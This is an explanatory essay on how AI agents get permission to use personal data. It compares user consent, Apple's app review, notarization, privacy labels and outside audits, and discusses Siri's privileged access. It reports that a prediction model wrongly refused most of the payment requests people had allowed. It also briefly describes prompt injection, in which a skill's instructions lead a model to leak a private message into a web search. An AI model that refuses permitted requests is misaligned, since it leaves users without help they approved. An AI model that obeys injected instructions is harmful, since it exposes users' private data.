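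Users may not have to write every rule themselves. Pirch and colleagues argue that each skill a user adds to an agent could declare the permissions it needs. The user would approve the list, and the agent's underlying software would enforce it each time the skill used a tool. A weather skill would then have no access to email, and a skill that summarises documents could not send anything over the network without explicit permission.

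This resembles the way phone apps declare their permissions, but a skill is less predictable than an app. It is mostly a description of how to do something, and the language model selects tools as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions each time it runs. Users therefore can't learn from a declaration what a skill will do. The declaration is still valuable as an upper limit on the skill's actions, because the limit holds even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

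None of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined fully had such a system. IronClaw, which its developers designed with security in mind, came closest, with four broad permissions. The researchers also expect the familiar problems of approval fatigue and users granting too much access. The precedent is discouraging, since few people read the old Android permission lists. A declaration would probably help more if the software refused obviously mismatched requests by default and asked the user only about the rest.

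Separate permissions for each skill also protect private data less well if all the skills share one model's context. Suppose a mail skill reads a private message, and the message is still in the context when a weather skill runs. The weather skill can't open the mailbox, but its instructions could tell the model to put the message into a web search. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool only the information it needs for its step, so the message would not be available when the weather skill runs.

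### Booking dinner with Ana under four designs

Suppose a user tells a new assistant to "book dinner with Ana on a free evening". To do this well, the assistant needs the user's calendar, Ana's contact details, a payment card for the deposit and a six-month-old message in which Ana said she had stopped eating shellfish. The table assumes that the system guards all four and that the assistant starts with no permissions.

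| Design | What the assistant can read | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask on first use | The whole calendar, all contacts, every conversation and the card | Answer four prompts now and none for the next dinner |
| Inference from action | The evenings, contact and message she selects, and the card for one payment | Make four selections, with no prompts |
| Prediction | Probably the calendar and Ana's details without asking, and anything else she approves | Probably answer prompts about messages and the card |
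| Written rules | Free evenings in the next two weeks, Ana's details, and the last month of messages with her | Write or approve the rules, then confirm the payment |

Under ask on first use, the assistant has the best chance of making a good booking because it can search everything and find the shellfish message. It can also tell Ana that Tuesday is impossible because the user has a clinic appointment. When the user books her next dinner, she won't be asked for permission again, and the assistant will still be able to read all her conversations.

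With inference from action, the assistant sees almost nothing it doesn't need. But the user has to look through her calendar for a free evening, which is much of what she wanted the assistant to do. She also has to remember that Ana said something about shellfish.

The row for prediction uses Wu's results for each type of data. The model was right about 92% of calendar requests and 76% of requests involving text messages, but only 59% of requests for payment details. It wrongly refused 87.5% of the payment requests that people had allowed. If the system required high confidence, it would probably ask about both the messages and the card. If it let the model decide everything, the assistant might read the messages based on a guess and then fail to pay the deposit.

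The written rules keep the reason for the clinic appointment private, because the assistant learns only which evenings are free. They also keep the assistant from seeing the shellfish message, which is more than a month old, so it may book a seafood restaurant. The user could extend the rule to cover a year of messages, but she would have to know that an older message was relevant.

Combining the four would work better than using any one alone. A lasting rule could let the assistant see free evenings and add events. The assistant could search the user's conversation with Ana on the device for anything about food and show the user the matching message, which she could share with a tap. She would then confirm the deposit. Each dinner would require only these two actions from her, and each time she would see exactly what she was sharing or paying for.

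## Vendor auditing compared with user consent

Vendor auditing means that the platform vendor checks apps through review, signing, entitlements and published rules, either instead of asking the user or in addition to it. No matter how the assistant gets permission to book dinner with Ana, the user has to trust software she can't inspect. Even if she chooses which message to share, she can't find out whether the developer keeps a copy. The vendor can check more than she can and act on what it finds.

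### What Apple can check and a user can't

A permission prompt shows the user the app's name, the data it requests and perhaps the developer's explanation. Apple can scan the app's code for known malware and for parts that read contacts or photos. It can also run the app on a test device, record which servers the app contacts and compare the results with what the developer declared. The app's signature links it to the developer's account and everything else that developer has published.

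Apple also hears from many users. Someone whose contacts leak probably won't know which app was responsible, but Apple would likely notice a thousand similar complaints about one developer.

However, even a perfect audit by Apple would leave some decisions to the user. Apple might establish that an assistant reads messages only to answer requests, but it can't tell whether a particular user would prefer that the assistant not read her sister's messages at all.

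### App review and software that changes afterwards

Apple reviews every app and update before it appears in the App Store. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to give reviewers a working login and keep their servers running during the review. Some of the rules cover issues that a permission prompt does not address. An app should request only data relevant to its main function. It may not use data collected for one purpose for another without further consent, unless the law allows it, and it should not secretly build a profile of the user.

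Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that reviewers evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, including more than 443,000 for privacy violations. Apple doesn't break down the privacy figure, so it could include anything from a badly worded explanation to data theft.

In the same year, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that developers had submitted as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed after review to commit fraud. An agent can change after review even if its developer is honest. The app on the phone may do little more than pass requests to a language model in a data centre, and the developer can replace the model or rewrite its instructions without submitting an update. A reviewer can confirm that the agent finds a hotel booking, but she can't test how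 next month's model will handle a stranger's email that contains a prompt injection.

Ordinary malware has already exploited this weakness. Kaspersky's *SparkCat trojan stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play* describes 11 apps in the App Store and 10 in Google Play that searched people's photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. People had downloaded the Google Play apps more than 242,000 times. One app, for food delivery, requested access to photos when the user opened a customer support chat, where the request looked natural. The malware got its search terms from a server the attackers controlled, so the attackers could have switched to looking for other private information without changing the app.

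Review and consent both failed here, because reviewers approved the apps and users agreed to a reasonable-looking request. Twenty-one apps are very few compared with the 2.2 million in the App Store, but the attacks had been going on since at least March 2024, and an outside security company reported them.

Apple seems to enforce its privacy rules mainly before release. Its *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists the ten grounds Apple cited most often for removing apps that broke its rules. They range from fraud, with 90,608 apps, to a tenth ground with 158, and none mentions privacy. Apple may count some privacy cases under fraud or its general legal headings, but the contrast with 443,000 rejections is still striking. Much of the behaviour that matters in an agent occurs after release.

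### Agents from outside the store

Many agents never go through app review. Developers can install Claude Code and Codex from outside an app store. Muse's Mac app runs without the sandbox that Apple requires in the Mac App Store, so Meta must distribute it some other way. Windows users can download an agent directly from its developer's website.

For Mac software from outside the App Store, Apple relies mostly on notarization. The developer sends the finished app to Apple, an automated service scans it for malware and checks its signature, and macOS checks for Apple's approval when the user first opens the app. No reviewer considers whether the app requests too much data. Notarization is stricter for iPhone apps from other stores in the European Union and Japan, because those apps must also follow some of Apple's review guidelines, including those on sharing personal data.

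A developer can pass the scan by leaving the harmful part out. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) describes a notarized Mac app that downloaded its malicious code only after the user had installed it. *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who predicted such an attack in 2019 and suggested that notarization is "security theater". That seems too harsh, because Apple could revoke the app developer's certificate once it learned of the attack. But notarization does very little about an agent like Muse, which isn't malware. A malware scan can't determine whether Muse's users understood what they agreed to.

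Levytam (2026), in *Apple Considers an App Store for AI Agents*, relays a report that Apple has discussed an agent store in which downloading an iPhone app could automatically install a companion agent. Apple could then review the agents, but someone who only wanted her bank's app might also get its agent without choosing to install it.

### Entitlements for backup and assistive software

macOS 27.3 combines vendor auditing with consent. Developers of disk-backup software and assistive technology can apply for entitlements, and people who install their apps then get the same experience as before the update, according to the Apple notice that Tsai reproduces. Users of other apps go through the new dialogs and choose folders or apps one by one.

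It is sensible for Apple to use what it knows about an app to spare people permission warnings. Apple can easily establish that SuperDuper makes backups, and someone who installs SuperDuper to copy her disk would allow the access anyway. A blind person setting up a screen reader shouldn't have to get through a series of alarming warnings first. Seeing fewer warnings may also help people take the remaining ones seriously.

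But an entitlement of this kind certifies an app's type, which is a poor guide to how the developer will treat the data. Suppose a company buys a backup developer and starts analysing customers' mail. The product still makes backups, so it still fits the category, and its users have seen fewer warnings than Muse's users. Apple could withdraw the entitlement only if it found out about the analysis.

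The categories also leave out some apps. The settings page now describes Full Disk Access as designed for apps such as backup and security software, but Apple's notice offers the entitlement only for backup. Tsai's own spam filter is neither backup nor security software. He can't tell whether the backup entitlement just skips some warnings or whether Apple now reserves certain functions for apps that have it. If Apple does reserve functions, it would be deciding which products can exist, and the user would have no say.

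An agent would be much harder to certify this way than a backup program, which does one job, because an agent's job depends on what its user asks for.

### Privacy labels that Apple does not verify

Since December 2020, App Store pages have shown privacy labels, which summarise what data an app collects and why. Developers fill them in themselves, and Apple states that it has not verified the information. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) checked labels against what apps actually sent.

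The researchers started with 366,685 iPhone apps, far too many to run, and selected apps partly because they used sensitive data or had labels that disagreed with their privacy policies. They ran 5,102 of these apps in full, recorded the data that left the phone and worked out what it was probably for. They found incorrect labels on 3,423 apps, or 67%. Of these labels, 3,281 left out some of the data that the app sent. Others gave the wrong purpose or an incomplete list of purposes.

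The 67% isn't an estimate for the whole App Store because of how the researchers selected the apps. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) cites a test of 1,687 iPhone apps in which 16% sent data without declaring it. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a test of 1,759 apps in which 80% of those that claimed to collect nothing contained code for tracking users. That is weaker evidence, since an app can contain such code without using it. Android has equivalent labels, and *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices.

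These studies chose their apps differently and counted different faults, so the true rate is uncertain. But even at 16%, about one app in six would have a faulty label, which is too many for a user to rely on any particular label.

Many developers probably don't know that their labels are wrong. Apps often include code from advertising and analytics companies, and developers have to declare whatever that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 of these companies' guides to filling in the labels and found 14 wrong, incomplete or vague. One analytics company's code collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare this.

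Since a university team could find these errors by running the apps, Apple could presumably find many more. Labels would be more reliable if Apple tested even a random sample each year and published the results.

Testing would reveal less about agents. Xiao and colleagues could see data leave the phone but not what happened to it on the company's server, so they didn't try to check whether developers linked it to a person's identity. A developer could truthfully label an agent as collecting emails in order to function, whether it looked up one hotel booking or kept hourly notes on all the user's relationships. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites earlier research which found that labels answer only a minority of people's privacy questions and often omit who receives the data.

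### The rule on sharing data with third-party AI

Apple tightened its rules on data sharing in November 2025 (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use*). The new wording requires apps to disclose where they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get the user's explicit permission first.

Apple does enforce this. In the forum thread *iOS App Review*, a developer reproduces a rejection notice for Tenkobo, an app that uses Google's Gemini. Apple demanded that the app explain what data it would send and to whom, and ask before sending it. The app's privacy policy also had to confirm that any company receiving the data would protect it equally well. The developer said that the app already did this and that they had sent a video to prove it, but they could not find out what was missing. This is only the developer's account, but rejecting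 an app without explaining what is missing makes it hard for an honest developer to comply.

The notice covers what the app tells its users and what its privacy policy promises. A reviewer can check both, but can't necessarily see where the data ends up. If an app sends a message to its developer's server, and that server forwards it to an AI company, the phone's network traffic shows only the first step. Developers may also have a reason to share more than they need. According to *Position* (2025), OpenAI has offered free use of its models to developers who share their apps' traffic with it, and the people whose data they share usually have no way of knowing.

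The rule also mentions only third-party AI. When Muse sends an email to Meta's servers, or ChatGPT sends one to OpenAI's, the company that made the app also receives the data. These companies still need permission to use personal data, but the duty to disclose AI sharing falls mainly on smaller developers who use another company's model. dig.watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* notes that the rule arrived ahead of Apple's own AI-enhanced Siri. The timing is weak evidence of Apple's motives, because users plainly benefit from knowing where their data goes.

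Vendor auditing doesn't replace consent here. Apple makes sure that the app asks, and the user then has one more prompt to read.

### Siri and the rules for everyone else

Apple writes and enforces these rules, and it also makes an assistant that competes with the apps they govern. Viticci points out that Siri AI has access comparable to Full Disk Access but doesn't go through the same steps or appear in the Full Disk Access list. He was responding to the journalist Mark Gurman, who argued that discouraging people from giving rival agents this access is convenient for Apple. By default, Muse can't read protected data until the user allows it, whereas on macOS 27, according to Heer, the user has to exclude an app to keep Siri or Apple Intelligence from accessing it.

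There is a good argument for treating Apple differently. A permission prompt works because the operating system enforces the user's answer, but Apple wrote the operating system, so its own prompt would not stop it if it wanted to read someone's messages secretly. Users also don't expect a prompt before the Finder lists their files. Heer adds that users have accepted Apple's licence and privacy policy, and that Siri has been able to read and send texts since the iPhone 4S.

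But this argument only covers protection against Apple. Prompts also tell people how software will use their data and let them refuse. Someone may trust Apple to store her messages and still not want an assistant to search them. Sullivan describes a demonstration in which Siri found a mention of coconut cookies in a user's messages and put the recipe in a party invitation for a group chat. Most people would like that, but they might not if the message had been about a fertility clinic.

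Trusting Apple doesn't protect the user from prompt injection, because the attacker is a third party. Sullivan considers Siri AI exposed to the same attack as other assistants.

Apple's concern for the other people in a conversation is also selective. It warned in October that Full Disk Access could compromise their privacy, but Heer points out that iCloud backups by default include the user's Messages history in a form Apple can decrypt. A user can turn on stronger encryption, but Apple may still be able to read copies of the same conversation in her friends' backups.

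Heer doesn't think Apple is restricting Full Disk Access to protect Siri's position, but he thinks Apple's existing restrictions are part of the reason Siri was so bad for a decade, because nobody could offer a proper replacement. Apple has more at stake now. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reports that the company is exploring ways to make Siri AI more useful to keep up with rival AI apps.

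The conflict of interest would matter even if everyone at Apple had good motives. A company whose own assistant doesn't have to go through the new dialogs has less reason to notice when they are confusing or ask too much. Apple could partly fix this without showing a red stop sign next to Siri. It could list Siri on the same settings page as other agents, show how many messages it can read and let the user switch off each source of data. The user could then compare Siri with Muse, and Apple's designers would have to use their own controls.

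### Unequal prompts in France and the European Union

France's competition authority has already penalised Apple over a prompt that treated other companies differently from Apple. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to show this prompt before tracking users. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) explains that if the user refuses, the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier. Publishers in France also needed consent under privacy law, and the prompt didn't meet that requirement, so users who were happy to be tracked had to agree twice.

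In March 2025, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million for abusing its dominant position in the distribution of iPhone and iPad apps between April 2021 and July 2023. The authority accepted the basic aim of Apple's App Tracking Transparency prompt but found the way Apple implemented it unnecessary (*Targeted advertising*, 2025). It also found that Apple had unfairly favoured its own apps and advertising, according to the lawyers Hintze and Piou in *French Competition Authority Fines Apple €150M Alleging Market Power Abuse*. Apple appealed, and as of April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal had not decided the merits (*Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*).

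If the decision stands, a vendor with a good reason for a prompt can still break the law by making it harder for users to consent to a rival's product than to its own. Critics could make a similar argument about Siri and the macOS 27.3 warnings. But the ruling would be an imperfect precedent, because it concerned advertising and Apple's control over iPhone apps, whereas Mac users can install software from anywhere.

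The European Union's Digital Markets Act (2022) requires designated "gatekeepers" to give other companies free access to the same operating-system features that their own services use, even without proof that they have abused their position. A gatekeeper may protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. The act also forbids gatekeepers from presenting choices in a non-neutral way that makes the rights it grants harder to use.

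These duties apply to the iPhone and iPad, but the European Commission's designation of Apple did not include macOS. They are therefore more relevant to iPhones, where Siri AI can read messages but users have no way to give Muse permission to do so. If the duty covered such access, Apple might have to open message archives to companies that users have good reason to distrust. Apple could treat the two assistants equally by lowering barriers for Muse or by asking users more questions about Siri's access, but only the second would do much for privacy.

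### How outsiders can check Apple

When a Siri request is too complex for the phone, it goes to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple says these servers don't retain user data and that outside researchers can inspect them. Normally, nobody could check such a promise, because a company could publish one program and run another. Apple's design tries to prevent this in roughly the following way:

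1. Apple publishes the software that the servers run and records a digital fingerprint of each version in a public log. It can add entries to the log but can't change old ones without being noticed.
2. Each server uses a key built into its hardware to prove which version it is running.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers running a version in the log can read it.
4. Researchers examine the published software for anything that would store or leak data.

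If Apple secretly installed a version of the software that kept people's messages, phones should refuse to send it anything. This protection is much stronger than a privacy policy. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher whom Sullivan interviewed, said that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that publishing it lets researchers and regulators check Apple's claims.

The phone still relies on the hardware that certifies the software. In June, Sullivan also cited a report that some of Siri's processing might run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. He wrote that until Apple opens that arrangement to the same inspection, users largely have to take the company's word that it is secure. Even complete verification would show only how the servers handle data, not whether Siri needed to read a message, and it wouldn't stop Siri from sending the message to the wrong person.

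Apple could extend this approach to its competitors by offering a shorter permission process to any agent whose servers pass the same test as Siri's, instead of granting entitlements only by category. Users would then see fewer warnings because the developer had proved how its servers handle their data.

Neither Apple nor the user can see what an agent stores, which companies receive it or what instructions the model gets. Independent auditors could check all three if they had access to the developer's servers. They would have to repeat the checks regularly, because the developer can change any of these. If the developer paid them, they would also have a conflict of interest. Heer thinks the underlying problem is that platform owners are doing lawmakers' job. A regulator, which would not be selling an assistant itself, could demand access from both Meta and Apple.

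| | User consent | Vendor auditing | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The user | The platform vendor | Auditors report, and a regulator or court may act |
| What they know | What she wants, but little about the software | The app's code and the developer's record, but little about its servers | Whatever they can test or have a right to inspect |
| Cost to the user | Time and attention | Little time, but fewer apps and features | Almost none directly |
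| Typical failure | She approves something she hasn't read or understood | The software changes after review, or the vendor favours its own product | The findings come too late |
| Recourse | She can withdraw permission, but the app may keep its copies | She can report an app, and its developer can appeal against removal | She can complain to a regulator or go to court |

Developers and users have little recourse against a vendor's decision. Developers appealed 26,305 App Store removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says most of the appealed removals involved illegality or fraud, which may well be true, but it is judging appeals against its own decisions. A user whose preferred agent Apple rejects can't appeal at all. Courts and regulators are more independent but much slower. Five years after Apple introduced its tracking prompt, the French case was still on appeal,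 and a developer could replace an agent's underlying model many times in that period.
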